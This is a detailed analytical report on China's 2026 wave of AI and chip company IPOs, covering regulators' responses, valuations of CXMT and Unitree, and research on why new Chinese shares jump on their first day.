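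Officials justified the policy by citing the cost of building models. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026) describes large models as a focus of global technological competition that requires sustained spending on research, computing power and specialists. It says Chinese developers are starting to commercialise on a large scale and urgently need access to the capital market. It also describes the developers' risks as manageable because investors know about them. Xinhua's *China greenlights IPO registration of major memory chipmaker CXMT* (2026) sums up the STAR Market's approach as easier entry with stricter disclosure.

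### The warning in June

Wu also promised that regulators would investigate and punish market manipulation, insider trading and hype tied to technology themes, according to Particle News' *China opens onshore and Hong Kong routes for AI startups* (2026). The CSRC planned guidance on the use of AI in the markets, to curb AI-generated share tips and the spread of rumours.

This was the closest the CSRC came to a direct warning about speculation in AI shares that summer. It came a month before the CXMT lottery and concerned people who break the law or spread hype, not those who lawfully buy shares at five times the offer price.

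The exchange's chair, Qiu Yong, told the same forum that the exchange would strengthen its risk monitoring and early-warning systems, as Coinlive (2026) reported. Qiu also promised progress on "countercyclical" tools, which push against the market's direction and could in principle restrain a boom as well as soften a fall.

### The July meetings and the support for share prices

A month later, regulators used such measures to soften a fall. After technology shares slumped on Friday 17 July, two state-owned investment companies announced on Sunday evening that they had been buying shares. China Reform Holdings had bought more than 50 billion yuan's worth and China Chengtong Holdings nearly 10 billion, according to a Securities Times report carried by Webull. Both promised to buy more with their own money and loans from a central bank facility.

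| Date | What the authorities did | What the market did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | | The Shanghai Composite, which covers the whole exchange, falls 3.05% |
| 19 July | State investors disclose about 60 billion yuan of purchases | Closed |
| 20 July | Wu meets eight investors; the CSRC's other leaders begin their own meetings | The Shanghai Composite rises 0.85% |
| 21 July | The CSRC finishes hearing 29 representatives of companies, brokers, funds and universities | The Shanghai Composite rises 1.8%, and an index of STAR Market shares 8.8% |
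| 27 July | New court guidance on insider trading takes effect | CXMT begins trading |

Wu met the eight investors, some of them small investors, at a brokerage branch in Beijing. They blamed the fall partly on risks from abroad and said it did not change the long-term upward trend, according to the CSRC (2026). Wu called investors the foundation of the market and promised to do everything possible to keep it running smoothly, make listed companies more transparent and reward investors better.

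After the second set of meetings, the CSRC (2026) said it would respond to the market's concerns and strengthen its "inherent stability". It asked brokers and funds to do more countercyclical investing, and experts to "speak out rationally". Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, took this as an instruction not to sell into a falling market and to keep commentary positive (Bishop 2026, *Stock market rescue progress; "Open" AI with Chinese characteristics*).

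Liu gave CXMT's coming offering as the reason for the meetings. The CSRC didn't mention CXMT in either of its two statements, but the investors who met Wu asked for stronger countercyclical adjustment in the primary market, where companies sell new shares. They most likely wanted fewer companies to be allowed to list while prices are falling, so new offerings were at least part of what worried them.

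Several other kinds of support arrived around the same time:

- About 40 listed companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, and insurers and investment funds bought more under a directive from Beijing, according to Chen (2026), in *Chinese Insurance Companies and Investment Funds Step Up Purchases Under Beijing Directive*.
- Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves, took in more than 300 billion yuan between 1 and 17 July. Over 100 billion of that came in the last two days, an analyst told Zhou (2026), in *Policy support paving way for rebound*.

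Nobody has published how much of the money going into these funds came from the state. Whoever supplied it, the largest inflows coincided with the steepest falls, so they were not enough to stop the slide. The rebound of 21 July didn't last either. The STAR 50 ended the month down 25.9% and the CSI 300 down 7.9%, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). (ChinaTechNews.com had put the CSI 300's fall at 9.6%. The exchange's figure is probably the better one.)

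Even then, the STAR 50 was almost 22% higher than at the start of the year. Its shares traded at 102 times the previous year's earnings, excluding loss-making companies. The authorities were supporting a market in which technology shares were still very expensive.

### Action against speculation

In its two July statements, the CSRC did not warn individuals about paying high prices for newly listed shares. Brokers did, and so did CXMT in its listing announcement. It is unclear whether the exchange issued alerts or suspended any accounts over trading in CXMT or Unitree.

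The rules that allowed the price jumps stayed in place between the two listings. Unitree's offering notice, which China Securities Journal (2026) printed on 7 August, refers to the same 2025 underwriting rules that governed CXMT's sale. New shares remained exempt from the daily price limit, and investors could buy CXMT shares with borrowed money on the first day.

On 24 July China's top court and top prosecutors revised their guidance on prosecuting insider trading, China Securities Journal reported. The revised guidance took effect on the day CXMT began trading, probably by coincidence, since such revisions usually take months to prepare. It covers trading on secret information, whereas much of the excitement about CXMT and Unitree was based on public news.

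Participants in both sets of meetings asked for closer regulation of quantitative trading, in which computer models choose and place the trades. Liu Jipeng, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Zhou that some of these strategies use technological advantages to profit at ordinary investors' expense. Stricter rules might make trading fairer by giving small investors better prices, but they wouldn't stop people from buying Unitree shares at 1,100 yuan.

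### Fewer new listings

Regulators seem to have had more effect by controlling the pace of IPOs, although they announced no change in policy. The table covers the Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing exchanges and uses figures from Yicai Global's *China's IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026).

| | January to June 2026 | July to early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 242 | 6 |
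| Applications reviewed | 103 | 40 |
| Applications that passed review | 99 (96%) | 39 (98%) |
| Reviews or registrations terminated | 32 | 43 |

The fall from 242 to six overstates the change, because applications always bunch in June. Companies can use their annual accounts in an application for only about six months, so many apply just before the accounts expire. The three exchanges accepted 152 applications in June 2025, China Daily reported.

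Still, six in four months is very few. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, the total number of applications the STAR Market had ever accepted was 1,046 on both 10 July and 31 July. Its listing committee reviewed no applications in those three weeks. But the CSRC approved two more STAR registrations during that time, so offerings that were nearly ready could continue.

Companies that reached a review passed as often as before, so any stricter selection must have come earlier. An investment banker in southern China said that meeting the basic listing requirements is not enough, because the department that accepts applications also screens them. The banker advised companies that are unsure to talk to the exchange first.

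Other bankers told Yicai Global in late August that policy towards unprofitable companies had not changed. They said more companies were applying after seeing others succeed, so more weak applicants were failing. This is plausible, but bankers who earn fees from listings have a reason to reassure clients.

In early September The Information reported that the CSRC had given some investment banks informal guidance on listings by humanoid robot makers. Before listing, a company would have to show sustainable revenue, and either progress in reducing its losses or meaningful innovation. The report came after Unitree's 45% fall, but also after a surge in private funding and IPO filings in the industry. It remains unconfirmed, according to China Money Network's *Chinese Regulators Tighten Approval for Humanoid IPOs Amid Unitree Robotics Debut* (2026).

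The exchange still accepted applications from companies that matter to national strategy, including one from Yangtze Memory in August. But by early October, more than three months after Wu's speech, it had not accepted one from Zhipu. Many of the companies whose applications ended in the second half were chip firms. Tian Lihui of Nankai University said such applications failed mostly because the companies' results no longer met the requirements.

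Slowing the pace of IPOs protects the prices of existing shares, because investors have fewer new ones to pay for. But it also makes new listings scarcer, and industry insiders gave scarcity as one explanation for Unitree's price.

### Offshore company structures

Beijing also wanted more control over how companies list outside the mainland. In a red-chip structure like Moonshot's, the listed company is an overseas holding company, so it is legally foreign even though its staff and technology are in China. Since 2023 the CSRC has required companies with most of their business on the mainland to file their overseas listings with it. The requirement covers red-chip companies and listings in Hong Kong.

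Regulators went further in 2026. Osawa reports in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that Moonshot unwound its structure after new action by Chinese regulators. The regulators did not ban such listings completely, but Momenta was only the second company that year to get permission, which suggests that permission had become hard to get.

Control over technology is probably part of the motive. A foreign buyer can take over a red-chip company by purchasing its overseas parent, without buying anything in China directly. Bishop noted a July Financial Times report that officials led by the Ministry of Commerce were consulting AI and chip companies on how to stop Western firms from acquiring China's advanced technology and leading start-ups. The report did not link these talks to the listing rules, but both policies help Beijing control who owns Chinese technology companies.

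The effect may be more choice for individual investors on the mainland, because a company incorporated there can sell shares in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong. By September, Moonshot was reportedly considering doing both.

### Hong Kong

On 12 October 2026 the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), Hong Kong's securities regulator, published its conclusions on rule changes meant to combat misconduct in new listings. The changes extend its supervision beyond pre-listing checks to the period after a company lists. They take effect in the first quarter of 2027, according to Caixin's *香港证监会修例打击新股失当行为 2027年首季生效* (2026).

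The SFC opened its consultation on the changes in March 2025, nine months before Biren, Zhipu and MiniMax listed, so it was not reacting to the AI listings. The new rules came too late to apply to any of the 2026 listings. Moonshot, which hopes to list in the same quarter, could be one of the first companies they affect.

The allocation rules that Hong Kong's exchange adopted in August 2025 had more influence on the year's offerings. The exchange wanted to improve pricing by leaving more shares for the institutions that negotiate the price. The rules also limit the effect of borrowing, because a fixed public offer like Momenta's doesn't grow when individuals borrow more. But each applicant can still get more of the shares by borrowing, which leaves fewer for the others, so the rules do little to discourage borrowing.

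### Financing strategic industries and restraining speculation

Wu held in July that the CSRC could prevent risks, regulate strictly and promote development all at once. The economic case for selling shares to pay for technology is reasonable, because chip factories and AI models need a lot of money years before they earn any, and a company that raises it by selling shares does not have to repay the money if it fails. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted in Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026), argued that such listings keep industrial capital in place and support China's long-term pursuit of self-reliance.

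The same article said that the market value of listed chip companies had passed that of the large state-owned banks for the first time at the end of June, and called this a milestone. High prices can be a sign of both successful industrial policy and speculation, and a regulator responsible for supporting the policy and curbing speculation has a reason to prefer the first interpretation.

Bishop made the critics' case on 21 July, writing that the authorities needed CXMT's coming debut to go well and, more importantly, needed investors to keep putting money into the market to fund the national technology strategy. If that is right, a blunt official warning that AI shares were too expensive would have worked against the government's plans.

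Coverage of the debut gives this some support. Six days after the CSRC asked experts to speak out rationally, the state newspaper China Daily published *CXMT shares soar after blockbuster IPO* (2026), which quoted two economists. Lian Ping said investors should have faith in the market, and Lu Zhe recommended more optimism. Neither speaks for the CSRC, and the article also included an estimate by Huaxi Securities that CXMT's value might settle at 2 to 3 trillion yuan, below its value at that day's close.

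The two aims conflict less on the first day of trading than this criticism implies. CXMT received 8.66 yuan for each new share, whether the price then rose to 10 yuan or to 49. At the first close, the shares it had sold for 66.6 billion yuan were worth about 377 billion, and the gain of about 310 billion belonged to the people and institutions that had been allotted them. Regulators could have tried to cool the first day's trading without reducing the money CXMT raised for its factories.

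High prices do help companies later, though, by making it easier to sell more shares, as Zhipu and Biren did in Hong Kong in July, and by encouraging private investors to fund the next start-up in the hope of a similar listing. Officials who want that funding to continue have more to fear from a long slump than from a volatile first day of trading. This fits what they did in the summer of 2026. State investors disclosed 60 billion yuan of purchases within two days of the July slump, while any tightening after Unitree's debut happened quietly, without an announced rule.

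## Earnings, offering rules or speculation: how the price jumps are explained

A first-day return compares two prices set by different people in different ways. CXMT's offer price was 8.66 yuan a share, and eleven days after the lottery opened, buyers on the open market were paying 49 yuan. Either the offer price was too low, the market price was too high, or both.

The earnings explanation is that 49 yuan was a reasonable price for a company with fast-growing profits and government backing. The rules explanation is that the offering rules kept the offering price down and the trading rules pushed the trading price up. The speculation explanation is that buyers paid more than any likely profits could justify because they expected to resell at a higher price. All three can be partly true of the same share.

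### Earnings and policy

CXMT best supports the earnings explanation. Before listing, it forecast a profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, which doubles to 100 to 114 billion for a full year. At its first close, the company was worth roughly 30 times that annual figure. Unitree's first-quarter adjusted profit was 40 million yuan, which comes to 160 million for a full year when multiplied by four.

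| | Company's value | Yearly profit used | Value divided by profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT, offer price | 579 billion yuan | 100 to 114 billion (forecast, doubled) | 5 to 6 |
| CXMT, first close | over 3.2 trillion yuan | 100 to 114 billion (forecast, doubled) | about 30 |
| Unitree, offer price | 61 billion yuan | 160 million (first quarter times four) | about 380 |
| Unitree, first close | 342 billion yuan | 160 million (first quarter times four) | about 2,100 |
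| Unitree, peak | 444.9 billion yuan | 160 million (first quarter times four) | about 2,800 |

Unitree would need an annual profit of almost 15 billion yuan, nearly nine times its 2025 revenue, for its peak market value to be 30 times its earnings.

Annualising part of a year's profit is crude, and it misleads in a different way for each company. CXMT's profits were rising so fast that doubling its first-half forecast gave too low a figure for the year. It earned about 78 billion yuan in the first half, and doubling that lowers the multiple at the first close to about 21. Using four times the third quarter's profit lowers it to about 15. But memory makers go through booms and slumps, and shares in such companies tend to look cheapest just when profits are about to fall, so a multiple of 15 or 30 is less reassuring than it would be for a company with steady earnings.

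Unitree seems to earn only a small part of its annual profit in the first quarter. Its adjusted profit for the first quarter of 2026 fell 53% to 40 million yuan, from about 85 million a year earlier. Gasgoo's *Unitree Technology Subscription Opens Today, Winning One Lot May Yield 200,000 Yuan* (2026) puts the profit for all of 2025 at nearly 600 million. If the two figures use the same definition of profit, the first quarter brought in about a seventh of the 2025 total. The same pattern in 2026 would give a full-year profit of about 280 million yuan, and the peak share price would be about 1,600 times earnings.

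Ma reported that a week after the debut, the shares had fallen 46% from their peak but still traded at about 877 times the previous year's earnings, compared with an industry average of 38.56.

Earnings could plausibly support CXMT's first-day closing price if the boom lasts, but not Unitree's. Yet the two shares rose by almost the same percentage on their first day, 466% and 460%, so the jumps can't have depended much on how much money the companies were making.

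Investors also knew about CXMT's forecast before it listed, and its prospects did not improve more than fivefold in eleven days. Good earnings can justify a price of 49 yuan, but they can't explain the jump unless something else had kept the offer price at five or six times yearly profit.

The chip designers that listed in the winter had no profits, so investors compared their value with their sales. Liimatainen (2025), in *How Chinese Chipmakers Are Igniting a New IPO Supercycle*, gives about 50 times sales for MetaX and 123 for Moore Threads, against 34 for Nvidia. The Moore Threads figure uses its offer price, and the MetaX figure probably does too. After first-day gains, the ratios were roughly 400 for MetaX and 650 for Moore Threads.

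American and Chinese government policy could justify some of the price jumps. The Next Web's *Unitree shares fall 45% from their debut peak, wiping out $30bn* (2026) reports that analysts see a STAR Market listing as a sign of government approval. Gao Xingkun, a fund manager at China Southern Asset Management, argued that it was unfair to judge robot makers on profit alone, because they were spending heavily on research before large orders had arrived. Gao compared them to China's electric-car makers in their early years.

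The comparison with early electric-car makers is partly fair, but investors in those companies also had to pick one that survived and avoid overpaying for it. Policy has the same weakness as earnings in explaining the price jumps, because everyone knew about it before the offer price was set. Zhongji Innolight's business also depended on AI, but its shares fell on their first day in Hong Kong.

### Offer prices below what buyers will pay

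Large first-day gains are normal in mainland China for companies in every industry. Before Unitree's debut, Gasgoo reported that new listings had risen 276% on average in 2026, but gave no source for the figure. The headlines about making 200,000 yuan seem to come from this average, since 276% of a 75,400-yuan lot is 208,000 yuan.

Better-documented figures are somewhat lower. The University of Florida's *Number of Offerings and Average First-day Returns on Chinese IPOs, 1990-2025* gives an average of 227.3% for 90 mainland offerings in 2025. Another 26 on the small Beijing exchange, counted separately, averaged 368.1%, and all 116 together averaged about 259%. After Unitree's debut, the press quoted a three-year average of 226%, very close to the 227.3% figure. The 276% could still be right for 2026, since the year's earlier STAR Market listings had done even better.

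CXMT and Unitree rose about twice as much as the 227% benchmark for an ordinary new share. Enthusiasm for AI can explain at most the gain above 227%, because new shares in companies that make ordinary products also rise by about that much.

The fullest study of why this happens is Qian, Ritter and Shao (2024), in *Initial Public Offerings Chinese Style*, published in the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*. Between 1990 and 2021, new mainland shares rose 172% on average, compared with 40.5% in Hong Kong and 17.5% in the United States. (Where a daily price limit held the shares back, the study measures the gain up to the first close that the limit did not affect.)

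For most of that time, regulators limited the offer price to a fixed multiple of a company's earnings. From June 2014 the limit was 23 times. The regulators feared that investors who lost money would blame the government. But they lifted the limit several times and later brought it back, so the authors could compare 2,367 offerings with a limit and 1,192 without one, all between October 1992 and 2018:

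- **With a limit:** the average first-day return was 222%, and the median 155%.
- **Without a limit:** the average was 60%, and the median 37%.

Not all of this gap comes from the limits, because market conditions and the kinds of company that listed also differed between the periods. After allowing for the year and the industry, the gap shrinks from 163 percentage points to 68. It shrinks to 45 after also allowing for individuals' demand, recent market returns and company characteristics.

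The 45-point estimate may be too low. A cheap offer price attracts applicants, so treating their demand as a separate cause hides part of the limit's effect. The gap was 61 points in a version of the analysis that replaced demand with a measure of how cheap the offer was relative to the market.

That is good evidence that price limits cause larger jumps, but the STAR Market has had no such limit since it opened in 2019, and Unitree sold its shares at 219 times earnings. Liimatainen's statement that regulators cap IPO prices is therefore wrong for MetaX and Moore Threads if it means a formal cap. Bankers and analysts say the exchanges guide prices informally.

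Qian and colleagues also examined what happened when the formal limit went away. They compared 215 STAR listings from 2019 and 2020 with 143 on Shanghai's main board, where the limit still applied:

| | STAR Market, no limit | Main board, limit of 23 times earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer price, as a multiple of earnings | 67 | 22 |
| Average first-day return | 160% | 171% |
| Return over the next year, compared with similar shares | −28% | −34% |

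STAR companies sold their shares at three times the multiple of main-board companies, yet the shares jumped by about as much (the difference between 160% and 171% is not statistically significant). If low offer prices fully explained the jump, it should have been smaller on STAR. The comparison is imperfect because two thirds of the STAR companies were in technology, compared with a fifth on the main board, and investors might have paid more for technology companies under any rules.

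The paper suggests two reasons why the jumps survived. One is that investors were very keen on new shares. The other is the rule that a STAR company's underwriters must buy some of the shares themselves. The rule is meant to make them check the company carefully, but it also gives them a reason to keep the offer price low.

The rules for choosing among institutions' bids also matter. Until September 2021, underwriters had to discard at least the highest 10% of bids. Since then they have discarded at most 3%. *The Impacts of Registration Regime Implementation on IPO Pricing Efficiency* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that offer prices rose and first-day returns fell after the change. The rules explanation predicts both results, but the paper leaves a proper test to later work, and other things in the market changed at the same time.

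Even the milder rule rewards institutions for guessing one another's bids, which is probably why CXMT's price was so near the bottom of the range.

### Few tradable shares and limited short selling

The rules can also raise the price once trading starts. Suppose 1,000 investors each want one share in a company, and their opinions of its value are spread evenly between 50 and 150 yuan. If 500 shares are for sale, the price will be about 100 yuan, the middle opinion. If lock-ups leave only 80 for sale, the price will be about 142, because the 80 most optimistic investors are enough to buy them all. The other 920 think the shares cost too much, but they own none to sell.

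If short sellers sold another 200 borrowed shares in this example, the price would drop to about 122. Rules restrict short selling on the mainland, so people who are sure an overpriced new share will fall can do little to push its price down. The Next Web reported that bankers and the hedge fund manager Yuan Yuwei made this argument about Unitree.

The argument about short selling is sound, but nobody has measured how much it matters for these listings. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues isolate its effect. Hong Kong's exchange planned to allow short selling of Innolight from its first day of trading there. The share price didn't jump, but Innolight already traded in Shenzhen, and the existing price there is enough to explain that.

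In the example, scarcity raises the price by 42%, far less than 460%. A much bigger effect would require investors to disagree much more about what a company is worth. They may well disagree that much about a maker of humanoid robots, since some may expect every factory to use its machines while others see little practical use for them. Such wide disagreement is less plausible for CXMT, which sells a standard product at known prices.

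Lock-up releases partly test whether scarcity is holding a share price up, because they add tradable shares on a known date. If it is, the price should fall as the date approaches or arrives. Results so far are mixed. Moore Threads fell sharply on its first release, while MetaX and Zhipu rose on theirs, although both had fallen beforehand.

New listings are also scarce in Shanghai, where only 21 companies went public in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 104 in Hong Kong. Yuan said investors chase the few opportunities they get because the mainland market does not have many good companies.

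### Speculation, and the replies to the warnings

Several professionals blamed the Unitree jump on speculation. Dong Baozhen, who had called the debut price wrong, said that excited markets produce bubbles and that all bubbles burst. Abraham Zhang, chairman of the venture capital firm China Europe Capital, attributed the debut jump to a desire to pump up the shares and sell them at a high price. Zhang blamed loopholes that let major shareholders cash in and pass the risk to small investors, and expected more such episodes.

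Part of this doesn't fit the facts, because Unitree's major shareholders were under lock-up and could not have sold their shares that week. The institutions and the investors who won shares in the lottery did sell, but they didn't need a loophole to do so.

*China's AI-fueled IPO boom hits $54 billion this year* (Chan, 2026) quotes Ruiying Zhao, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, asking whether enthusiasm for AI is enough. Zhao thought a lasting market would need steady revenue, visible profit margins and realistic valuations.

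The valuations were unrealistic by ordinary standards. After its July fall, the STAR 50 still traded at 102 times the previous year's earnings, so it must have started the month at about 138 times those earnings.

In the middle of that fall in prices, fund managers and analysts at HSBC Jintrust and UBS expected strong profits at AI companies and foreign investors' interest in diversifying into Chinese assets to outweigh the bad news, Zhang reported on 15 July. Chen Ping of HSBC Jintrust said demand for Chinese-made chips was already showing up.

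If spending on AI grows by about 50% a year until 2030, as Chen thought it might, and profits grow just as fast, profits would rise about fivefold over four years. If share prices did not change, the index's valuation would fall from 102 times earnings to about 20 times, which is ordinary. Investors who bought at the end of July would then earn nothing but dividends until 2030, while profits caught up with the price they had paid. If profits grew more slowly than spending, these investors would do worse.

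The reply was partly right about what followed. CXMT's first-half profit was far above its forecast, and foreign institutions became some of its largest holders, but neither kept prices up. The STAR 50 had its worst day of the month two days after the article appeared, and it fell another 24% in October.

Qian and colleagues obtained trading records for 783 offerings on the Shenzhen exchange between 2009 and 2012, and found that individuals did about 96% of the buying on the first day. Institutions that had bid for shares in an offering rarely bought any once trading began. Fewer than 4% of successful bidders and just over 2% of unsuccessful ones did so in the next six months. Institutions that had received shares in the offering sold 55% of them within a week of being allowed to.

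The professionals wanted these shares at the offer price but had almost no interest in them at the market price, even though the average jump was then only 36%. This is some of the strongest evidence that first-day prices are too high, because these investors had studied the companies most closely. But they may have been after a quick profit and never formed a view of the long-term value. The CXMT debut may also have been different, because large orders made up much of the buying that day.

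The same study found that individuals' demand predicted first-day returns better than institutions' demand did. Across the full sample, an increase of one standard deviation in the retail subscription multiple, measured on a logarithmic scale, was associated with a first-day return about 26 percentage points higher. CXMT and Unitree don't follow this pattern, since Unitree's multiple was 34 times CXMT's but its first-day return was slightly lower.

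### What winning the lottery does to investors

If the listings encourage speculation, it might also spread to other shares. Gao, Shi and Zhao (2018) tested this in *Does Good Luck Make People Overconfident?*, using records from the Shanghai exchange, where Shi worked. Winning an allotment depends on luck, so any later difference between winners and similar applicants who missed out is unlikely to come from skill.

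The researchers took about 2.8 million cases in which an individual won an allotment between June 2014 and September 2016. They matched each winner with a loser who held a similar amount of stock and had traded about as often. They compared how the two groups traded in the three months before the allotment and the three months after, leaving out the new shares.

Before the lottery, eventual winners and losers both had a turnover of 365%, meaning they traded more than three and a half times the value of their holdings in three months. Afterwards, turnover rose to 411% for winners and 383% for losers. Winning raised turnover by 33 percentage points after adjusting for wealth and market returns.

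The extra trading did not improve winners' returns. Over the three months, their returns fell by 1 percentage point relative to the losers' and by 2 points relative to what they would have earned by leaving their holdings alone. The effect on trading shrank to 9 points in months four to six and to under 4 in months seven to nine.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, in which people who have been lucky expect to stay lucky. Some details fit that explanation well. Turnover rose by 35 points among people with newer accounts, but by only 14 points among more experienced investors. People who had won many times before showed no effect.

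Reinvestment probably explains some of the increase in trading. Winners who sold their new shares had cash, and buying other shares with it counts as trading. The study found that the value of winners' other holdings rose by about 10%, and presents this as a further sign of confidence. But 10% of the median portfolio of 150,000 yuan is 15,000 yuan, close to the average profit from winning of 15,655 yuan, so many winners may simply have reinvested their profits.

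This can't be the full explanation, because turnover still rose by 14 points among people with at least 1.5 million yuan in shares, for whom the profit was about 1% of their holdings. The *Journal of Corporate Finance* published a version of the study in 2021 as *Does good luck make people overconfident?*

Most lottery winners were still better off after their trading losses. The poorest tenth gained about 15,000 yuan overall, and the second-richest tenth about 5,000. The richest tenth ended up 7,600 yuan worse off than if they had lost the lottery, because a small percentage loss on their large portfolios was more than the prize.

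In the study, winners' market-adjusted returns fell by 1.2 percentage points. The average CXMT applicant owned at least 866,000 yuan of Shanghai shares. A 1.2-point loss on 866,000 yuan would be about 10,400 yuan, or half the first-day profit on one winning lot. The true loss in 2026 was probably smaller, because STAR Market investors need two years' experience, and experience weakened the effect. The study's 2014 to 2016 sample also covers a boom and crash in Chinese shares, when people were already trading heavily.

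The study does not directly explain why new shares jump in price, since it excludes trading in them. It does suggest that a lottery with 7.7 million winning numbers could increase trading in the rest of the market for a few months.

### Which observations would separate the explanations

All the explanations imply a large jump, so its size can't show which one is right. The returns of people who buy at the first close are more informative. These buyers didn't benefit from a low offer price, so their returns depend only on whether the market price was right.

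| Main cause of the jump | Returns from the first close, compared with similar shares | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Strong earnings | Normal | Profits meet the high forecasts |
| Offer price too low | Normal | Jumps shrink when companies can charge more |
| Few tradable shares, little short selling | Poor | The price falls as lock-ups end |
| Speculation | Poor | The price falls without bad news about profits |

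Long-run returns therefore divide the four causes into two pairs, and it takes other evidence to choose within a pair.

Deng and colleagues tried a short version of this test on 452 STAR listings between July 2019 and August 2022. On average, the shares were 147% above the offer price at the first close and 132% above it by the 21st trading day. They treat the later price as the fair value and the difference as overreaction. By that measure the overreaction was small, since on those averages a buyer at the first close was down about 6% after a month. The result suggests that low offer prices caused most of the jump.

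But a share need not reach its fair value within a month, especially when most of the company's shares are still under lock-up. Deng and colleagues would find no overreaction in CXMT because it traded about 20% above its first close a month later, but by December it was about 20% below that close.

Qian and colleagues followed their 215 STAR listings for longer and found that they lagged shares in companies of similar size and valuation by 15.5% after three months, 21% after six and 28% after a year. On average, an investor who paid 100 yuan at the offer price had 260 yuan at the first close and, if similar shares stayed flat, about 187 yuan a year later. A little over half of the average jump therefore lasted and the rest disappeared, so both pairs of causes seem to have contributed.

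The same sum gives a rough picture of the recent listings:

| | First-day return | Share of the first-day gain still there | Date of latest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 425% | 35% | 7 December 2026 |
| MetaX | 693% | about 39% | 27 November 2026 |
| Biren (Hong Kong) | 76% | none | 3 November 2026 |
| CXMT | 466% | 76% | 4 December 2026 |
| Unitree | 460% | 86% | 1 December 2026 |

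The three stocks that had traded for most of a year did worse than the STAR average of 2019 and 2020. CXMT and Unitree look much better, but they had traded for only about four months, and Unitree's figure is unstable. It was 36% at its October low. Unlike the figures in the research, none of these is adjusted for movements in the wider market.

Moore Threads' first-day buyers lost half their money in a year when the company's sales probably more than tripled. CXMT's first-day buyers lost a fifth, although its profits were well above its forecast. These falls despite strong results suggest that the first-day closing prices were too high. They could also mean that investors had expected even better results, or had begun to worry about the end of the memory boom.

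It is harder to tell whether scarce shares or speculation caused the jumps, because each strengthens the other's effect. A small number of tradable shares raises the price little unless many investors want to buy. The release of another 1.52 billion CXMT shares in late January 2027 will be a better test than most. CXMT is large and profitable, so if its price falls steadily before that date while memory prices hold up, scarcity will be the more likely explanation for its earlier jump.

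A full year of returns from the first close will be available for CXMT in July 2027 and for Unitree in August, but even that may be too early to judge. Qian and colleagues studied 883 offerings made from 2009 to 2012, when there was no limit on offer prices. Buyers at the first close were 11% behind similar shares after one year but 10.5% ahead after three.
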